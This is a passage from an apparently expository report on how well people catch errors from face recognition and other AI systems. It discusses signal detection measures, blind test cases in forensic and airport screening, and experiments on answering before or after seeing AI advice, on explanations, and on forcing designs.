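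Another part of Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is also a much weaker demand than hiding the machine's answer. The article does not forbid blinding, though, and the software already has to support the two verifications. It could hide each person's answer from the other until both have submitted, and the log would then show that neither had seen the other's conclusion in the system.

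## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

To measure how many errors its reviewers catch, an organization has to give them cases whose answers it already knows. A log can show that two reviewers worked separately, but not whether either would have noticed a wrong candidate. Testing reviewers on the known cases without any machine output shows whether they can tell right candidates from wrong ones. Hiding the cases in ordinary work shows whether they do so when they can see the software's answer, have other cases waiting, and may not have seen an error in the past week.

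Reviewers can perform very differently with and without the machine's output. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) told people what a simulated face recognition system had decided about pairs of faces. Participants often failed to correct the system, even when it was wrong only about pairs that people usually judge with more than 89% accuracy. Reviewers like these need a screen that influences them less, or more time, rather than more practice at comparing faces. But if reviewers also fail the test without machine output, the faces are too hard for them, and the organization needs better reviewers or another kind of evidence.

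### Why the share of errors caught is not enough

A reviewer who rejects every candidate catches every error. A useful test therefore includes right candidates too, so that it can separate the reviewer's sensitivity (*d′*) from the criterion (*c*), the amount of resemblance the reviewer demands. Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | d′ | c |
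|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben catches 98% of the errors and Anna 84%, but Ben is no better at telling faces apart. He requires a closer resemblance before he accepts a match, so he also rejects half of the correct matches. If he became less strict, his results would look like Anna's. Carla can't match Anna's results by becoming more or less strict.

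An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, evidence to the UK Parliament from White, Towler and colleagues, gives an example from trials of live face recognition in London. The police reported a false positive rate of 0.1% by dividing the errors by the number of people who walked past the camera, while the University of Essex reported 80% by dividing them by the number of people the software had flagged.

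### What 801 untrained reviewers caught

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* tested only people's ability to compare faces. Its 801 volunteers had no training in the task and saw no scores or verdicts, so the software could influence them only through its choice of faces.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of strangers would pass. The four thresholds separated the false matches into three bands, and the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each. They added the three lowest-scoring genuine pairs above the strictest threshold. Each volunteer judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

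| Strictest threshold the pair of strangers passed | Volunteers accepted the pair | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10% follows from *d′* and *c*.)

The volunteers therefore caught about 91% of the false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest. The paper's statement that detection rates "dropped by more than half" is a mistake, since the share of false matches caught fell by only about an eighth. The share that volunteers missed more than doubled.

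They also recognized only 67% of the genuine pairs. These pairs were unusually hard, and three quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different". The positive values of *c* are consistent with this. Volunteers who expected most pairs to be genuine would probably have caught fewer errors.

The photographs were also sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike most surveillance stills. But the researchers picked the hardest pairs in each band, and trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers.

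A volunteer's "same" was worth less when the lookalike was closer. The likelihood ratio was 67 / 8.5, or about 7.9, in the loosest band and 67 / 21, or about 3.2, in the strictest. But a stricter threshold can still leave far fewer errors overall, because the software makes far fewer. Suppose it compares a million pairs of strangers and the volunteers review every pair that passes:

| Threshold | False matches by the software | False matches left after review |
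|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 to 3 |

(One pair in a million would pass even the highest threshold. The experiment didn't include such pairs, so the last row allows for volunteers missing anywhere from 21% to all of them.)

The strictest of these thresholds leaves about a thirtieth as many errors as the loosest, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. However, it also makes the software reject more of the right people. With good photographs, the software rejected at most 1% of them at every threshold, but it would presumably reject many more with dark or blurred stills.

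Volunteers also caught more errors from some algorithms than from others. In the strictest band, the values of *d′* and *c* imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth, although all four were about equally accurate on their own. The paper suggests that buyers should consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors. This is sensible, but each figure is based on only three pairs of faces, and the order might have been different with other pairs.

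### Harder candidates from better software

A police reviewer usually has to search a list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists of eight faces that commercial software had found among more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half of the lists included the right person, in a photograph often taken many years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the person was absent.

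| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained people | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist face examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 50%. The untrained people and the passport officers scored slightly lower because they so often chose the wrong person, although they were not just guessing, since a random pick from eight faces is seldom right. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the right person was in the list, they were as likely as the others to say that nobody matched.

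Years of service made no difference among the passport officers or the examiners, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and again neither experience nor training predicted who did well.

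The amount of daily practice may matter more. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested novices and professional reviewers in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*. Fitzgerald cites error rates from this work of 19% for novices, 24% for professionals who made up to ten comparisons a day, 18% for those who made 11 to 50, and 10% for those who made more. However, the passport officers who did no better than untrained people checked about 60 lists a day. People who are good at comparing faces may also be more likely to get jobs where they do it constantly. An organization should therefore test each reviewer instead of relying on experience of either kind.

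Heyer and colleagues also timed the answers and found that correct ones tended to come quickly. People seemed to start guessing if they did not find a match early on. Lists of 100 faces made both novices and professionals slower and less confident. The software could record how long each decision takes, and the case manager could send slow acceptances to a second reviewer.

Better face recognition software doesn't make the reviewer's job easier. White, Dunn and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people had chosen the non-matching faces for lists of ten, and participants made errors 30% of the time. They think their own lists were harder partly because software had searched a huge database for lookalikes. That software predates the neural networks that made face recognition much more accurate. According to Argueta and colleagues, Clothier and colleagues' examiners did worse with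 lists from newer software, both at finding the right person and at noticing when that person was absent.

This is probably because weak software makes some mistakes that people can easily spot, such as ranking a stranger highly because the lighting or the angle of the head is the same. Good software responds mainly to the face, so the strangers at the top of its list look like the person in the probe image. Mueller and colleagues report that Carragher and Hancock found that people tend to do poorly on the same pairs as the software. As software improves, the errors that people catch easily may therefore disappear first. An organization should measure its reviewers again after a software upgrade, because the old figure may be too high.

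### When errors are rare

Good software also makes fewer errors, and people may miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues describe, participants missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

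This can happen without any loss of ability or attention. Suppose a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 wants to be right as often as possible. If *p* is the share of candidates who are right, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half the candidates are right, *c* is 0 and the reviewer misses 16% of the wrong ones. If 90% are right, *c* falls to about −1.1 and the reviewer misses 54%. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 93%, so the reviewer seems to be doing better while letting through more than half of the errors. An organization that mainly wants to catch errors should therefore not judge its reviewers by overall accuracy.

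*You shall not pass* describes experiments in which people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether 20% of the pairs were mismatches or 20% were matches. Reviewers in a passport office who search for people with a second identity may therefore miss real matches, which are rare because, by one estimate, only about one application in 400 is fraudulent. A police reviewer who goes through a long list of candidates also rejects most of them. A second reviewer who mostly receives good candidates is probably more likely to accept wrong ones.

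In some experiments, people were not significantly less accurate when errors were rare. Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people advice from a real face recognition program and made 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs of faces mismatches. People were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The test was weak because the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each decision whether they were right, while two other studies that found no effect on accuracy did not. People may learn from such feedback how rare mismatches are.

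### Test cases hidden in ordinary work

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports use hidden tests. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners then see threats more often and learn whether they caught them, and the airport can measure each screener's performance. At many airports in the European Union, a screener who catches too few has to take more training and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the added images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

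Most crime laboratories test their examiners openly, and examiners may take more care when they know they are being tested. In a US study from 1977, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as ordinary cases than on declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its tests.

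Staff in a separate quality division invent a case, with a name from a fake name generator and a real street address in Houston. For a fingerprint test, they leave their own prints on a smooth surface, sometimes smudging them, and lift them onto the cards that Houston police use. The local fingerprint database holds their prints under false names. The invented crime is always a burglary, a car theft or something similar, because examiners search prints from such crimes only in the local database. A wider search would find the staff members' real names.

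From 2015 to 2018, the division submitted 973 test samples across several kinds of forensic work. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognized only 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes case managers as a requirement for a blind testing program. In a face search, the case manager who already controls what the reviewer sees could also add the test cases.

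CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) summarizes two years of Houston's fingerprint tests, with 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints, even though the right person was always in the database. For all but two of these prints, the computer search had not returned the right person, so the examiners could not have found the match. An ordinary test, which gives examiners two prints to compare, would not have revealed this problem.

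Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 67.7% of the prints with the best image quality and 31.0% of those with the worst. A single average would hide this difference, and a laboratory that tested itself only with clear prints would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

### How many test cases it takes

A perfect score can mean little if the test is short. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of wrong candidates, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one at which this chance is 5%:

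(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

| Wrong candidates shown, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who catches 100 out of 100 errors may still miss about one in 33. If the reviewer misses 20 out of 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. To distinguish reliably between a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and one who catches 90%, an organization would need to test each on about 200 wrong candidates.

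Houston's fingerprint result looks solid by this measure. For roughly 200 of the test prints, the top ten search results did not include the right print, and examiners never picked a wrong one. If each print counts as a separate trial, the rate of wrong matches when the right print is missing is probably below 1.5%.

The laboratory's firearms tests are harder to interpret. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 test cases in which examiners had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 143 comparisons, the items came from different guns, and examiners never called them a match. By the formula, the error rate could still be as high as about 2%. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 106 of these comparisons, and if only the other 37 are counted, the error rate could be as high as 8%. The comparisons were also not fully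 independent, since one bullet could appear in several of them. In addition, each result was the joint opinion of two examiners.

The laboratory reasonably accepted inconclusive answers, because they do not implicate anyone and some of the evidence was meant to be difficult. But they are not evidence that an examiner could have told the guns apart. A report on hidden tests should give the number of inconclusive answers separately instead of counting them as successes or leaving them out.

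The firearms section aimed for about one test case a month, or roughly 5% of its work. At that rate, 300 cases would take 25 years. Face reviewers can accumulate test cases faster. If a reviewer checks 40 candidates a day and 5% are tests, half of them wrong candidates, the reviewer will see 100 wrong test candidates in about five months. Pooling several reviewers' results gives an answer sooner, but it hides differences between people, which were very large among the passport officers.

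### Whether test cases resemble real errors

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 of the projected threat images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

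Screeners probably catch unrealistic images more easily, so the 88% is likely to be higher than their detection rate for real threats. The difference need not be large. Even if screeners had caught every one of the unrealistic images, they would have had to catch

(88 − 34) / (100 − 34) ≈ 82%

of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. But real attackers may hide things better than any test image does. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores are more useful for comparing screeners with each other than as an absolute measure.

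A face search makes realistic test cases easier to produce. White, Dunn and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into the candidate lists that staff review every day. To produce a wrong candidate, the case manager could take an image of a volunteer, remove the volunteer's photographs from the gallery and run an ordinary search. The software then returns only wrong faces, selected in the same way as its real mistakes. The volunteer's image should be as dark or blurred as a typical probe image. The case manager must also remove the test before a detective sees the result, because the wrong candidate is a real person.

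The tests also need a mix of easy and hard errors that matches real work. Suppose reviewers miss 8.5% of easy errors and 21% of hard ones, as the 801 volunteers did. If 80% of the test errors are easy but 80% of the real errors are hard, the measured miss rate will be 11% when the true rate is 18.5%. An organization can avoid much of this problem by reporting separate results for clear and poor images and for close and distant lookalikes, then weighting them by how often each occurs in real work.

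The tests can change how reviewers behave, because they make errors less rare. This is a benefit while the tests continue, and is one reason airports use them. But an organization that tests its reviewers heavily for a month and then stops can't assume they will keep catching errors at the same rate.

Errors that nobody has thought of are the hardest to test for. Before Angela Lipps's arrest, a laboratory might not have thought to include a test case in which the face on a fake ID matches the right photograph but does not belong to the person who used the ID. An organization that discovers a real mistake should therefore turn it into a test case and check whether other reviewers would have caught it.

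## What experiments show when people check other AI outputs

Doctors, fact-checkers and chatbot users also have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. Researchers have tested several of the same measures on them, such as delaying the AI's answer or making people commit to their own first. The results depend a lot on what the researchers count. A measure can help people catch more of the AI's mistakes without changing overall accuracy, or raise overall accuracy while making those mistakes harder to catch.

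### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order of advice with 70 American doctors, nearly all internal medicine specialists. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

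The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw its analysis before they answered. In the other, 43 doctors answered first using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
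| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered first.)

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This is good evidence against a rule that people should always answer first, but it is not conclusive, because it was one of several comparisons and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

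The order may also not be the real reason for the difference, because the AI received the answers that doctors pasted in. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time if the AI had received them, and 3% of the time if it had not. The AI's instructions had told it to disregard the doctor's answers. Doctors who answered first therefore got a less independent second opinion. A better system would give the AI only the case and hide the result until the doctor had answered.

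In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The software flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that cutoff should look much alike on an X-ray, so a jump in diagnoses there is probably due to the flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the flags reported 25% and 40%, so answering first roughly halved the flag's influence, from 28 percentage points to 15.

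Answering before seeing the AI's flags did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right on 90% of the findings when they answered first and 91% when they saw the flags early, compared with 94% for the AI alone. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who saw the flags early did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance.

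After giving their first answers, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Some of this reluctance was reasonable, since only 52% of the AI's flags were correct. But advice is of little use if people almost never take it, even when their first answers are independent.

People may also judge the advice by whether it agrees with them. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgements. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a randomized study in which AI help did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, but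 the radiologists gave its advice too little weight.

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study were more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. After seeing the AI's response, the doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. This may be because they read a written critique of their reasoning, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, but the tasks were also very different.

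*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved towards an AI's estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

A value of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51, so an expert who would have said 40 and was told 60 would typically settle on about 50. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. However, the AI influenced experts more under time pressure, even though time pressure does not make its estimates more accurate.

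### Early labels and late alerts in breast screening

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

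| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The AI was fictitious, and a real product that made so many mistakes would presumably lose its users' trust. The experiment shows that a suggested label can badly mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

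Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. For scans that the AI marked falsely, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63% of readings either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so false marks may influence very experienced readers more than these results suggest.

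Marks also change where people look. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* cites a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support became more accurate. They spent longer on the areas with lesions but looked at less of the breast. Radiologists could therefore become more likely to miss a cancer that the AI does not mark, even if they find more cancers overall.

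A system can instead wait for the radiologist's decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied such a system in Germany, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If a radiologist using the AI software called a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

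The software showed 2,233 alerts, on fewer than 1% of the examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had breast cancer. The radiologists had already judged these mammograms normal, so the alerts led them to correct mistakes, although the other radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. Radiologists also rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not just obeying the software. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out whether any of the rejected alerts pointed to cancers that were missed.

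After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Radiologists using the AI did not call back more women for further tests. The 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the increase.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, so this was not a randomized trial. Some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had already tagged as normal, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have caused harm.

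The "normal" tag is a weakness in the design, because radiologists could see it before they read the mammogram. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where the tag was hidden, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. The gap is consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful. But the counts are small and the rates are unadjusted, so it could also be due to chance or to which examinations the radiologists chose to read with the software.

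The late alerts probably worked better than the late flags on the dog X-rays because they were rare and the AI was confident about them. Each alert also showed the radiologist where to look again. Similarly, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School concluded from the study of 227 radiologists that advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not.

People who see an AI's output after making their own judgment may not look carefully again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's results and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, it was mainly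 because they trusted the AI.

### Suggested labels and the missing "I don't know"

People who label data for training AI often start from a label that a model suggests. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task with 295 people recruited online. Participants decided whether each of 80 faces was a real photograph or AI-generated. Each face came with a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half the suggestions were wrong.

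Participants agreed with the suggestion on about 48 faces when they were told it came from an AI and 47 when they were told it came from people, a difference that could be due to chance. Their averages imply that they agreed with roughly 76% of the correct suggestions and 43% of the wrong ones. In an earlier study, people who saw no suggestions classified the same faces correctly about 72% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 72% of the correct suggestions and 28% of the wrong ones. Wrong suggestions therefore seem to have lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it.

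Among people who saw AI labels, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Among people who saw human labels, trust in other people made no such difference. The two groups followed their labels about equally, as in Howard and colleagues' experiment with pairs of faces, although Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI advice may be especially likely to bias people.

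A suggested answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they stood to gain or lose money, the rate with advice rose only to 7%. This is a serious problem for a check that relies on reviewers answering "inconclusive" when the evidence is poor. Reviewers could judge whether the evidence is good enough before seeing a suggestion, as in sequential unmasking, but the experiments did not test this.

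### Explanations, sources and opposing arguments

Unlike a face search, a language model can generate reasons for its answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether these reasons help people check facts. They gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to check. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same passages.

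| | Claims only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Workers spent about one minute on each claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, their accuracy was worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, so they apparently did not notice the errors. Giving workers both the explanation and the passages reduced this problem, but did not make them more accurate than the passages alone.

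The model in that experiment is now old, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with answers from GPT-4o. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions after seeing a model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
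|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers when they saw nothing else because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. Sources without an explanation were the only addition that clearly helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Still, people with sources accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so requiring everyone to click might produce a smaller improvement.

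Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it did not. So people usually missed even errors they could have found without opening a source.

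Explanations work better when people can use them to check the answer quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. In two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions least with full explanations, more with partial ones, and most with none. They could easily check a path by adding up the lengths along it, but checking a paragraph about history may require another source.

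Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune. To argue against it, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof of other visits. Someone might believe that argument on its own, but it looks weak next to the argument for the claim. Seeing both sides made workers less likely to follow wrong explanations, but they were still no more accurate than workers who read the passages.

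How convincing an argument sounds is a poor guide to its truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise or lower belief substantially, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models as more informative when the models argued for the conspiracy. However, later corrections reversed the effect, which is another reason to show people the other side.

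### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested three of these with 199 people. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were correct about three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

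| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not possible |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, without reducing overall accuracy. But people who never saw the AI's suggestion did much better on the same meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that writing down an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

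Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, others considered what would happen if a key step changed, and others did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews, people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so users' preferences are not a reliable way to choose between designs.

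*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Bias is persistent*, 308 people without professional training used a risk assessment tool on a criminal case. Irrelevant details biased their assessments even when the most relevant information came first. The participants still saw those details, whereas sequential unmasking, as forensic laboratories now use it, removes them.

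Forcing designs may help some people more than others. They tend to help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The psychiatric study found the least benefit among people who scored low on this trait. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers who used an AI to decide on loan applications, so selecting reviewers by this trait would be premature.

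Answering before seeing the AI's output usually takes only a little longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray whether or not they answered first. Everett and colleagues' doctors took 688 seconds per case if they answered first and 631 if they did not, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimated that showing the AI's marks after a first reading added 78 seconds per scan, but this increase was not statistically significant.

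Getting people to accept these designs may be a bigger obstacle. In *To Trust or to Think*, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to catch fewer of its errors. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the researcher Riva, who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate some friction but ordinary users to abandon systems that demand effort. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing designs have sometimes made automation bias worse, and that doctors who are interrupted too often can suffer from alert fatigue. The German screening system avoided much of this by interrupting radiologists only when it strongly disagreed with them.

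### Which measures work for which tasks

Few of these measures have been tested on more than one or two kinds of task:

| Measure | Where it has support | Where it failed or remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Reading X-rays, where it made people follow the AI less | Diagnosing written cases, where seeing the AI's analysis first was at least as good |
| Alerting people only after they decide | Breast screening | No randomized comparison with early labels |
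| Giving sources | Fact-checking and factual questions | Most people did not open the links |
| Giving explanations | Problems where the explanation makes checking easy | Fact-checking and factual questions, when the AI was wrong |
| Giving arguments for both sides | Fact-checking, where it reduced over-reliance | No more accurate than reading the passages |
| Asking about assumptions | Reviewing AI plans and drafts | Not tested in medicine or fact-checking |

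As with verdicts on pairs of faces, a more persuasive display improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. If the display raises people's accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is wrong, the share of the AI's answers that are right has to be greater than

l / (g + l)

| More persuasive display | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when it is wrong | AI must be right more than |
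|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: flags shown at the start, not after an answer | 2 points | 4 points | 67% of the time |
| Claims: an explanation instead of passages | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Questions: an explanation added to sources | 6.5 points | 8.7 points | 57% |
| Meals: a suggestion shown at once, without forcing | about 5 points | 19 points | 79% |

These thresholds are rough, since some of the gains and losses could be due to chance. But many current AI systems have accuracy above all of these thresholds, so showing the AI's answer early will often give the best average result.

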